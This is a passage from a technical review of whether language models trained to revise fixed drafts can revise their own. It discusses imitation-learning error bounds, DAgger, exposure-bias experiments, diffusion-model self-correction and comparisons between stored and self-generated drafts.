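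SRPO's test on news articles is a more extreme case. Its training data had Reddit posts but no news articles, so the total variation distance is 1 and the ratio C is infinite. The bounds therefore don't rule out complete failure, yet revision raised the win rate, probably because success depends on only a few features of a draft, such as whether it omits the main event. If so, the bounds also hold when the distance is measured between the distributions of those features alone, and that distance may be far smaller. But nobody knows which features a given network relies on, so nobody can compute it.

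The KL penalty also gives little assurance. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 between the old and new distributions of drafts therefore limits the extra error to 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 or more, the bound no longer limits it. For 300-token drafts, an average log ratio of 0.01 per token is enough to give a divergence of 3.

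### Errors that compound

A 2010 theorem by Ross and Bagnell gives the classical bound for tasks with many steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates it. If a policy differs from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, then the policy's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

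*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains informally why the bound grows with the square of T. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers, and incurs the maximum loss on all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and can lead to a loss of up to T.

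The bound is tight, in the sense that for some problems the extra cost really does grow with the square of T. Kääriäinen gave an example in 2006 in which a learner predicts the next item of a sequence. It errs with probability ε if the previous item is correct. When it has to read its own predictions instead, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2.

The same formula results if each output has probability ε of switching from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, relative to the one before it. A mistake then persists until another mistake cancels it.

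| Expected mistakes at ε = 0.01 | 1 step | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, T²ε | 0.01 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Kääriäinen's example | 0.01 | 0.15 | 29 |
| No compounding, Tε | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |

In an example designed to be bad, compounding triples the expected number of mistakes over five rounds and multiplies it by 29 over 100 steps. Few systems revise a draft 100 times, but even a short text can have 100 tokens, so these bounds are more alarming for writing token by token than for rounds of revision.

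If only the last draft counts, the bound grows with T rather than T². The last draft can differ from the expert's only if the learner made a mistake in some round, and the probability of that is at most Tε. In Kääriäinen's example, the fifth output is wrong 4.8% of the time.

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* also applies the quadratic argument to a setting closer to revision, where a model attempts a task repeatedly and reads the record of its earlier attempts. A model trained on stored records may have a small error on them, but the records it produces itself drift away from the stored ones, so its error per attempt can grow in proportion to the number of attempts. Training on records from the current model removes this growth. Like the original theorem, this result is about the worst case.

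### Recovering from a bad revision

The T²ε bound allows for a learner that never recovers from a mistake. Ross and colleagues have another bound for when recovery is possible, in which the extra cost is at most uTε. In this bound, ε is the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches. The recoverability constant u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

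The proof starts with the expert acting at every step and replaces it with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T replacements adds at most u times the probability that the two would act differently at that step. If u is 1, this gives the bottom row of the table above. If a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, point out that recovery is often impossible in settings where mistakes are dangerous.

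Because the prompt is always part of the state, a good enough expert can throw away a ruined draft and start again. A bad revision then spoils only one round, and u is about 1. If only the last draft counts, the expert can undo a mistake from any earlier round, so only mistakes in the last round matter.

However, u describes what the expert could do. The learner benefits only if it has a low error rate on its own bad drafts, because these are among the states over which this bound averages ε. Training on fixed drafts does not ensure that low error rate.

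### Dataset Aggregation

Ross and colleagues designed Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, to get a low error rate on the learner's own states. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert at work and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches. The expert may take over some of the time, but less and less as training goes on.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
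4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

For revision, the expert would have to write its own revision of each draft that the model produces, including drafts that are themselves revisions.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario stuck against one. A policy trained only on the recordings often got stuck against obstacles, and more recordings didn't help. With DAgger, early policies also got stuck, but the program supplied the right move, and later policies learned to get free.

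The benefit was much smaller on handwriting recognition, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read a word letter by letter and used each predicted letter to help predict the next. Ross and colleagues note that the program's own predictions were only a small part of its input, since it received the image of each letter regardless of what it had predicted before. Revision probably falls between these cases, because the prompt doesn't change but the draft may be most of what the model reads.

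The theorem says that after a number of iterations roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has a total cost of no more than

expert's cost + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. The term ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected during training, so it is small only if some policy can handle all of them. The theorem also has several assumptions:

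- The expert can answer a query about any state.
- The training loss is bounded and is never smaller than the rate of disagreement with the expert.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction from a single minimum.
- The expert's share of control shrinks quickly enough.
- Each iteration has unlimited data. With a few trajectories per iteration, the proof needs a number of iterations that grows with u²T².

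The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. The theorem's unspecified constant is also a problem when there are few rounds. Over five rounds the total cost cannot exceed 5, and the constant alone could be that large. The theorem is a good reason to collect corrections on a model's own drafts, but it doesn't guarantee much about five rounds of revision.

### When access to the expert does not help

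The T²ε bound limits the extra cost that results from a given error rate, but it doesn't give the number of demonstrations needed to reach that rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that a learner can solve Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example perfectly after a single demonstration. They therefore looked for limits in terms of the number of demonstrations, N, and proved that for any learning method there is a problem with |S| states on which the expected extra cost is at least of order |S|T²/N.

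This holds even if the learner can query the expert during N episodes, as in DAgger. In a state it has never visited, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead. The worst-case problem is built so that the learner cannot recover from a wrong guess there. Without recoverability, DAgger therefore has no advantage over plain imitation in the worst case.

In revision, the effect of each action is known, since the next state is the text just written. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can then reduce the extra error to order |S|T^(3/2)/N, and that no method can improve on the exponent in general. For five rounds, the factor that depends on T falls from 25 to about 11. The absolute sizes of these bounds are uninformative for revision,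 because |S| counts every possible text as a separate state.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge the quadratic bound from another direction. They study plain imitation with the log loss, the negative log-probability of the expert's actions, which is also the usual loss for training language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

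8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon T does not appear in the bound. If each step can earn up to one point, R = T and the shortfall grows linearly with T. If only the final result earns a point, R = 1 and the length makes no difference.

The result assumes realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The policy class must also not grow with T, which is plausible when one network with shared weights handles every step. If the expert chooses its actions partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² when there are rewards at every step.

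Errors do not compound in this bound because the proof treats each trajectory as a whole. The learner and the expert go through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever one we follow. Minimizing the log loss summed over a whole demonstration keeps this probability low, and a disagreement can lower the total reward by at most R. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these assumptions no method that queries the expert can do better across all problems. DAgger can still help if every step has its own separate policy.

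In experiments by Foster and colleagues, performance did not drop on a simulated walker or an Atari game as the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps. But a small language model trained to close brackets in the right order failed more often on longer sequences. They attribute this to the task, since longer sequences need a more complex policy and the assumption of a fixed policy class no longer holds.

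*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey, objects that nobody can minimise a neural network's loss exactly, and finds no studies of how the remaining error affects performance. But Foster and colleagues show that if the loss per demonstration is ε_opt above its minimum, the shortfall grows by an amount of order R · ε_opt. That loss is a sum over steps, so if training leaves a fixed excess at every step, the shortfall depends on T again.

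The theorem would apply if an expert revised the model's own first drafts over several rounds and the model imitated the results. It does not cover a reviser trained on stored preference pairs, which contain no expert demonstrations and start from drafts other than the model's own. The bound is also too weak to be informative for large networks. If we count every possible setting of the weights, a model with a billion 16-bit weights has a log|Π| of about 11 billion, and the bound would fall below 0.1 only after nearly 900 billion demonstrations.

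### Recent theory for language models

Many developers have found that language models learn better from their own outputs than from stored ones. Compounding errors may not be the reason. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reason is often a failure of realizability, meaning that the model cannot write what the expert writes.

To test this, they used reinforcement learning to turn small models into experts on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, then trained the original models, as students, to imitate the experts. Imitating stored answers was enough to match the expert, and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the expert scores them, added nothing. When the stored answers came from a source the student could not represent, such as a far larger model, imitation fell well short.

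They also prove that this problem can arise with a horizon of one. Suppose that a skilled editor usually repairs a proof with a theorem that the model cannot use. The model could repair it by checking cases one by one, but the editor writes such a repair only once in C times. A model that learns only from stored examples then needs a number of examples proportional to C, and this number does not depend on the number of rounds.

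Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that if the learner can query the expert on its own trajectories, it only needs to be able to represent how good each action is, not the expert's whole way of acting. This is not enough in general when the learner has only stored demonstrations. In their experiments on simple control tasks, querying the expert helped most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

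Noise in the expert's behaviour is another possible explanation. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that takes a random wrong action with probability η. If a learner has only stored demonstrations, the number it needs to match the noise-free expert over T steps grows roughly as (1 − η)^−(T+2). With 20% noise, this factor is about 5 for five steps and nearly 8 billion for 100. If the learner can query the expert on its own trajectories, the number grows only polynomially. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, since the two kinds of training also performed similarly in Sriraman and colleagues' experiments when there was little noise. It also suggests that noisy corrections are a much smaller problem over a few rounds than over a long text.

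In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study preference pairs, which none of the results above cover, though their models write answers rather than revise them. Their analysis assumes that preferences follow a hidden quality score, that the policies have a simple linear form, and that the ideal policy is among them. A learner that only has stored pairs needs about C/ε² of them to come within ε of the ideal policy, where C now measures how poorly the stored responses cover those the ideal policy would write. If another model wrote the stored responses, C depends on that model's coverage.

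A learner that keeps collecting preferences on its own new responses needs only about C · log(1/ε) of them, because each batch comes from a better policy and has better coverage. At ε = 0.1, C is multiplied by 2.3 for this learner and by 100 for one trained on stored pairs alone. This difference is the closest the theory comes to a case against training on stored pairs alone, but nobody has extended it to a model that reads and revises a draft.

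Another result counts against training on a model's own past outputs. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) construct a problem with two steps and two candidate policies. In terms of revision, the bad candidate often writes a kind of draft that the good candidate cannot handle. The good candidate almost never writes such drafts, so this weakness hardly matters in use. But if training starts with the bad candidate, many of the collected drafts are of this kind, so the good candidate looks worse and training keeps the bad one.

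Both DAgger and ordinary on-policy distillation can fail this way. Liu, Wei and Zimmert propose fixing this by giving a draft less weight when judging a candidate that would rarely have produced it. They also show that learning from the expert's stored outputs can be as efficient as learning from the student's, if the expert's outputs cover everything the student might write. So drafts from an earlier version of a model are not automatically better training material than drafts from someone else.

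### Draft mismatch and compounding over five rounds

The one-round bound and the bound for many rounds can be combined. Suppose that only the last draft counts, and that the expert always revises a given draft in the same way. For any first draft, the probability that the reviser departs from the expert within T rounds is a number between 0 and 1, so the argument for one round applies to it. If training started from fixed drafts, this probability averages at most Tε over them. On the model's own first drafts it is therefore at most

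Tε + TV(P, Q).

In the example of the circular proofs, ε was 0.01 and the distance between the two sets of drafts was 0.19. Over five rounds, compounding contributes at most 5 points and the mismatch in first drafts up to 19. The two limits would be equal only at round 19. If the loss from every round counts, both terms are multiplied by T, so the comparison doesn't change. For one to five rounds, then, the source of the first draft can easily matter more than compounding.

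This calculation is optimistic about later rounds because it assumes a low error rate on every draft the expert would produce along the way. SRPO's training pairs include no such sequences of drafts, so the only limit on its error from round two on is the one-round bound, reapplied each round with a new, unknown distance.

All of these figures are upper bounds, so the actual error could be much lower. If the reviser failed on 1% of circular proofs and 1% of all other drafts, its first-round error would stay at 1% however common circular proofs became, but the upper bound would still be 20%.

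## Exposure-bias experiments: models that read their own output

The oldest experiments on how models handle their own text study continuation rather than revision. Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, but then have to continue their own. A model trained to revise fixed drafts has a similar problem when it revises its own.

### Teacher forcing

Developers usually train language models by teacher forcing. The model predicts each token of a training text from the text's own earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use, it predicts from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

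*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-2, a 2019 language model, continued an article about the blockade of Savannah in the American Civil War. GPT-2 set the next events in the spring of 1788, some seventy years too early, and then dated everything that followed to December 1788.

A model revising its own 300-token draft starts from 300 tokens it generated, much as if it were continuing a long passage of its own text. If it was trained on fixed drafts, the drafts it saw in training came from another source. Writing the revision then adds ordinary exposure bias, because the model predicts each new token from the revision tokens it has already generated.

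However, a model that continues a text should mostly stay consistent with it, which teacher forcing rewards, while a reviser has to consider that the text may be wrong. If models tend to stay consistent with their own errors, as GPT-2 did with the date, this should hurt revision more than continuation. But a reviser has been trained on flawed text, unlike a model trained by teacher forcing on good text.

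### Do errors accumulate?

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest version of GPT-2 on 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, with continuations of up to 512 tokens. As a stand-in for the ideal writer, they used a GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia articles. The error at each token is the gap between the two models' predictions, measured as a KL divergence. Let ε be the average error per token on human text, and R the total error over l tokens of the model's own text. If errors did not accumulate, R would be lε, so the excess error is

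(R − lε) / lε.

This excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length. Its size depended heavily on how GPT-2 chose its tokens. It was highest, at 70%, for a search that keeps the five most likely continuations at each step. It was 61% when the model always took the most likely token, 39% when it sampled from its own probabilities, and 25% when it sampled from a slightly flattened version of them. Over 500 tokens, the worst-case bound of T²ε would allow 500 times as much error as there would be without accumulation, but GPT-2 made at most 1.7 times as much.

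Arora and colleagues also explain why perplexity, the usual quality measure, misses this effect. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts held-out human text. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on human text, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. The first correlation is high almost by definition, since both numbers come from human text. Testing a reviser on held-out fixed drafts can likewise miss its failures on its own drafts.

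The study's main weakness is that its stand-in for the ideal writer is itself a GPT-2 model trained by teacher forcing. Strange text is as far from this model's training data as it is from that of the model being evaluated, so the stand-in's predictions there may not be a good standard. The link between excess error and quality is also inconsistent. Methods with less excess error mostly produced less repetitive text, but the five-way search had more excess error than taking the most likely token, and its text was less repetitive.

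In an earlier study, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after human text than after its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 words.

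Whether the model continued human text or its own hardly mattered. BLEU, a score for overlap with human writing, differed by at most about 0.3%, and the difference did not grow with length. Scrambling the words in the human text lowered the score much more, by a factor of 1.06 at the shortest length and 1.10 at the longest. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters scored continuations of human text 0.02 to 0.04 higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 higher for consistency with the preceding text, but the model's own text was also harder to be consistent with.

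BLEU is a crude measure, so He and colleagues also built a test where they knew the correct probability of each next word. They generated all the training text with one model, the source, and trained a smaller model on it. The smaller model's next-word predictions were 1% to 3% further from the correct probabilities after its own text than after the source's text. After scrambled text, they were almost 90% further off. As the smaller model kept writing after scrambled text, its predictions improved again, which they call self-recovery.

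The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the 39% excess that Arora and colleagues found for ordinary sampling builds up steadily over about 500 tokens, it would be only about 5% at 60 tokens. He and colleagues used a different measure and could have missed an effect close to that size. The studies still conflict on whether the effect grows with length. A draft of several hundred tokens is closer to the range that Arora and colleagues tested.

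He et al. point out that a model that ignores all earlier words would pass their test perfectly. Pásztor et al.'s reviser may have done equally well on all drafts for the same reason.

### Training on self-generated tokens

The classic remedy for exposure bias is scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015. During training, each earlier token comes from the training text with some probability and from the model otherwise. The model practices continuing its own text, but the target is still the next token of the training text.

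This can make the target wrong. Suppose the training text is "Paris is the capital of France" and the model has written "The capital of France is". The sixth word of the original is "France", so training would teach the model to write "The capital of France is France". The original becomes a less sensible continuation as the model reads more of its own tokens.

Scheduled sampling worked with small models but was too slow for large ones, because training has to stop at every token while the model generates. In *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed two methods that need less computation. One of them, batch-scheduled sampling (BASH), prepares texts that mix original and model-generated tokens in bulk between rounds of training. It takes only 20% of the tokens from the model, to limit the problem with targets.

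Their other method, reference-answer-based correction (RAC), changes the training targets. The model first writes a complete answer without seeing the reference. It then gets the reference answer in its prompt and predicts the most likely next token at each position of its earlier answer. Where the predicted token differs from the one it wrote, the predicted token becomes the training target. In one arithmetic problem, the model had computed 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000. Given the reference answer, it predicted a 2 in place of the second 4, which gives the correct 482,000. This is close to DAgger, with the same model, given the reference answer, as the expert.

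| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | BASH | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, wins against the human summary | 27.0% | 28.1% | 28.0% |
| General questions, wins against GPT-4 | 8.0% | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| Grade-school arithmetic | 56.8% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 13.1% | 14.6% | 13.8% |

The gains are modest, and some of them may come from extra training, since both methods continued training the model in the first column. Cen and colleagues attribute the small gain on summaries to their short length, which leaves little room for errors to build up. Choi and colleagues used the same kind of Reddit summaries for SRPO, so exposure bias within the text is probably not a major problem there.

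Neither method teaches a model to edit. A model trained with RAC learns what should follow the first digits of its own answer, but if it still writes a wrong digit, it can't change it.

### Models that have made mistakes make more

These studies all used models without reasoning training, and most of the models were tiny by current standards. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger models on a deliberately easy task. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the experimenters name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. An update counts as correct if the model adds the right number, even if the total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake does not automatically make later updates count as wrong.

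Almost all models were near-perfect on the first turn. But for Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50%, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have dropped in later turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, larger models did better, and the largest, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. The length of the history was therefore not a problem for them. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in every model without reasoning training, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn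 to produce the most likely continuation, and after a series of wrong answers that may be another wrong answer. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so size alone does not help.

The Qwen3 models with reasoning training did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely text. Another possible reason is that they worked out each turn from scratch, since their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. For models without reasoning training, deleting the earlier turns also helped. Telling them to reason step by step did not remove the problem, and telling them to check their answers removed only part of it.

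The result is encouraging for revision only if the reasoning models detected the errors and avoided making more, rather than ignoring the earlier answers. The experimenters wrote the wrong answers in these histories, so the test shows that errors in the context cause further errors, but not that a model's own errors are worse than someone else's.

### Diffusion language models

The closest parallel to revision comes from diffusion language models. They start with a row of blanks and fill in several at once, rather than writing from left to right. They choose each of these tokens independently, so the tokens may not fit together. For example, if both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would make sense, a model may fill two blanks with "New Angeles". In the basic design, the model can't change a token once it has written it. Newer versions can, so in effect they revise their own drafts.

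LLaDA2.1, a model from 2026, learns to correct its own output by training on artificial mistakes. Training replaces some tokens in a correct text with random ones from the vocabulary, and the model has to restore the originals. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of "capital" turning into "banana". Such errors are easy to see, but in use the model has to correct its own errors, which are fluent and plausible. In one problem about a bus, LLaDA2.1 worked out the correct distance of 1,440 km and then gave 4,440 km as its final answer.

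Yao's method, Self-Generated T2T, takes its errors from the model's own output instead. It hides part of a correct text and has the model fill the gaps. The model then learns to restore the original token wherever it filled a gap wrongly and to leave its correct tokens alone. Yao briefly trained the smallest LLaDA2.1 model further in this way on 50,000 educational web pages and left the editing procedure unchanged.

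| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per answer before | Edits per answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school mathematics | 82.3% | 87.8% | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| Trivia questions | 43.7% | 44.6% | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Everyday physics | 82.4% | 84.0% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 130.2 | 86.0 |

The retrained model made fewer edits than the original on every test and never lost accuracy, so many of the original model's edits were probably useless or harmful. On one trivia question, the original model rewrote its answer for 7,819 tokens without reaching a usable result, while the retrained model wrote "labrador" and stopped.

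But the comparison is with the released model, which had no additional training. Yao notes that a fair baseline would be trained on random errors, using the same texts and the same amount of computation. The largest gain, on school mathematics, also came with longer answers and two and a half times as many passes through the network. More computation per answer could account for part of that gain.

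In *DMax*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) started from LLaDA-2.0-mini, which cannot edit, and trained it to recover correct text from its own predictions. They also trained a baseline on random tokens instead, keeping all other training settings the same.

| Test | Original model | Trained on random errors | Trained on its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.6% | 68.7% | 92.1% |
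| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.8% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.2% | 15.2% | 83.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 80.6% | 23.4% | 79.2% |

Training on random errors made the model far worse than one that never edits. According to Chen and colleagues, it had trouble fixing wrong tokens (a low recovery rate) and kept changing right ones (a high harm rate). The model trained on its own errors kept nearly all of the original accuracy while writing about twice as many tokens per pass.

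The two trained models also used different editing procedures. In DMax, a token predicted with low confidence enters the next pass as a blend of that token and a blank, which marks it as less reliable. Separate tests on GSM8K suggest that the editing procedure accounts for only a small part of the difference at ordinary speeds. When the model fills every blank where its confidence is above 50%, training on its own errors raises accuracy from 78.0% to 90.1% without the new procedure, and the procedure adds another 2 points.

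The most extreme setting is also the closest to revising a complete draft. The model fills a block of 32 tokens at once, even where its confidence is low, and then improves the block over several passes. The original model, which cannot edit, scores 0.9%. Training on its own errors raises the score to 68.2%, and also marking the low-confidence tokens raises it to 90.4%. So when many errors occurred together, training the model on its own errors was not enough, and it also needed a record of its confidence in each token. An ordinary reviser gets only the text of its draft, without this information.

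*BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison. Liu and colleagues left the writing model unchanged and trained a small detector to find wrong tokens. The writing model then erases the tokens the detector flags and fills the blanks again. Because the writing model never changes, the errors the detector trains on cannot become outdated. They trained one detector on the writing model's own errors and another on random tokens, with everything else the same. As a further control, they erased tokens at random. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for an 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model.

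| Tokens written per step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.4% | 70.3% | 61.3% | 56.2% | 47.7% |
| Detector trained on random tokens | 75.7% | 70.7% | 63.6% | 58.4% | 49.4% |
| Tokens erased at random | 75.8% | 72.0% | 66.6% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Detector trained on the writer's errors | 76.7% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 67.5% | 59.5% |

At four tokens per step, the detector trained on the writer's errors adds 11.3 points and the one trained on random tokens adds 2.2. Erasing tokens at random works better than the second detector but takes more computation. The second detector probably flagged very little, since answers took an average of 40.5 passes with it, compared with 39.8 without correction and 50.4 with the first detector. Unlike the DMax baseline, it seems to have failed by leaving errors uncorrected. Both detectors used the same flagging threshold, and a lower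 threshold might have helped the second.

On MBPP the choice of errors mattered less. At four tokens per step, training on random tokens improved the score by 5.2 points, compared with 9.2 for training on the writer's errors. An editor can therefore learn something useful from errors that look nothing like the ones it will have to correct, but how much depends on the task.

Liu and colleagues also tried training the writer along with the detector, in a smaller model. Accuracy after correction was 62.6%, compared with 63.5% when the writer was left unchanged. The difference is 11 answers on a test of 1,319 problems, which is too small to show whether changing the writer during training is a problem.

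### When the editor stays too close to the draft

In all of these comparisons, the remedy is better training data. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret, 2026) compares that remedy with changing how the model uses its current draft. Its models solve puzzles such as Sudoku by starting from random numbers and cleaning up the whole grid step by step. With the standard procedure, which keeps each new grid close to the last one, a model trained in the usual way produced a valid grid for 31% of puzzles with 21 clues.

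Training on the model's own intermediate grids raised the score to 87%. Training on grids with random wrong symbols also helped, but less. Changing the procedure raised the original model's score to 95% without any new training. At each step, the model predicted the finished grid, and the next step started from that prediction plus fresh noise, with no direct influence from the previous grid. Combining this procedure with the new training gave 98%.

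So the original model had already learned most of what it needed to solve the puzzles, and the standard procedure was preserving its early mistakes. Similarly, a reviser may leave some unfamiliar errors in place because it tends to stay close to its draft, rather than because it can't correct them. If so, it would be worth testing whether a reviser does better when it writes a new answer after reading the draft than when it edits the draft directly. Writing a new answer may lose good details from the draft, which matters little in Sudoku but a great deal in a long report.

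Training on the model's own predictions did not always help. With one of the other procedures, it lowered accuracy on a graph problem from 94% to 88%. Drozdova and colleagues also tried training on errors from several successive predictions instead of one, but this did no better. They consider the mismatch only partly solved, because a long series of steps can still lead to grids unlike any in training.

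### From tokens to whole responses

The diffusion experiments are good evidence that an editor should practice on errors like its own. They do not show that fixed drafts are bad practice material, because random tokens differ far more from a model's own errors than drafts by people or other models do. A Reddit summary that omits the first date is fluent and wrong in a plausible way, much like one the reviser might write. In the experiments by He and colleagues, scrambled text did far more damage than the model's own text, which shows how much the degree of mismatch matters. The 23-point gap on GSM8K in DMax is therefore not an estimate of how much a reviser loses by training on someone else's drafts.

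Corrections are also much easier to collect for tokens than for complete responses. Researchers can take any finished text, hide some of it, let the current model fill the gaps, and compare the result with the original. This gives them the model's latest errors, and a correction for each, with one extra pass. A complete response written by the model has no original to restore. When a model omits the first date from its summary, many different summaries would repair the omission, and the one in the dataset may differ from the draft in every sentence. A reviser trained to produce that summary would learn to replace its drafts rather than repair them. Scheduled sampling has the same problem with its targets.

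Even a single token often has several good alternatives, but BackPlay counts a token as correct only if it matches the original exactly, so a harmless synonym counts as an error. DMax reduces this problem by using the model's own carefully written answers as the originals, which makes differences in style less likely. But this limits what the model can learn, because the training data has no examples better than those answers.

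Having many right answers is less of a problem when a program can check them. Drozdova and colleagues used some puzzles with several valid solutions. They trained the model toward only one solution per puzzle but accepted any valid one in testing, and training on the model's own errors still helped. Programs can similarly check whole responses in mathematics and programming. For a summary or advice, someone has to judge whether the revision is better than the draft, and a stored preference pair records that judgment only for its two responses.

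## Tests that change only the source of the draft

The most direct way to test whether revision skill carries over to a model's own drafts is to have the same model revise both stored drafts and its own, keeping everything else the same. A few experiments come close to this and find large gaps between the two. The gaps are difficult to interpret because drafts from different sources usually also differ in how hard their errors are to fix.

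### Stored first attempts and new ones

Kumar and colleagues made the comparison on competition mathematics. They collected answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired wrong answers with right ones, and fine-tuned the model to write the right answer after the wrong one. During training, they tested it on first attempts from the initial model, which had also produced the drafts in the training data, and on its own first attempts at that point in training.

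The correction rate on stored drafts from the initial model rose during training, clearly on the training problems and slightly on new ones, but the rate on the model's own current attempts fell substantially. One might have expected the improvement to carry over with little trouble, since the stored drafts came from an earlier copy of the same model.

By its final scores, however, the fine-tuned model had become better at revising its own drafts. On 500 test problems, it repaired 11.3% of its wrong drafts, compared with 9.7% for the untrained model, and spoiled 6.9% of its right ones, compared with 30.0%. These scores may come from a point in training before most of the decline, or the curves may count something slightly different. The curves are still good evidence that skill on stored drafts can improve while skill on new ones gets worse, but they are weaker evidence that the training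 did more harm than good.

A reviser that ignored its draft could produce much the same curves. If it solved every problem from scratch and always gave its most likely answer, it would correct a stored draft whenever it could solve the problem, but it would repeat its own wrong answers. As training taught it to solve more problems, its score on stored drafts would rise, while its score on its own wrong drafts would fall to zero as it stopped using drafts. Kumar and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model often returned its first attempt unedited. They treat this as a separate problem, behaviour collapse, but it may account for part of the gap that they attribute to unfamiliar drafts. Running the reviser with no draft would help to show how much.

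Kumar and colleagues also compare stored drafts with the model's own drafts on programming, using Gemini 1.0 Pro. The stored drafts are faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, and come from a repair test called MBPP-R. The model's own drafts are its answers to HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. The recovery and harm rates below are calculated from the shares they report.

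| | Untrained model | Fine-tuned on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored faulty programs repaired | 47.3% | 59.8% |
| Own programs right at first | 53.7% | 56.1% |
| Own programs right after revision | 56.7% | 54.3% |
| Recovery rate on own programs | 17.1% | 9.7% |
| Harm rate on own programs | 9.1% | 10.9% |

Fine-tuning added 12.5 points on the stored programs, but on the model's own programs, revision gained 3.0 points before fine-tuning and lost 1.8 after it. But HumanEval has only 164 problems. The model repaired 13 of its own drafts before fine-tuning and 7 after, a difference that could easily be chance.

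Besides the source of the draft, the two tests also differ in their problems, and the fine-tuning used problems from MBPP, the collection from which the repair test, MBPP-R, was built. MBPP-R contains only wrong programs, so a model is not penalized for rewriting every program it receives.

Kumar and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a reviser on its own drafts. It repaired 60.6% of the stored programs, almost the same as the fine-tuned model. But when each model revised its own HumanEval drafts, this one gained 12.2 points, and the two models' changes in score differed by 14 points. Differences between the problem sets can't explain why the revisers were nearly equal on the stored programs but so far apart on HumanEval, a gap that tests on stored programs alone would not have shown.

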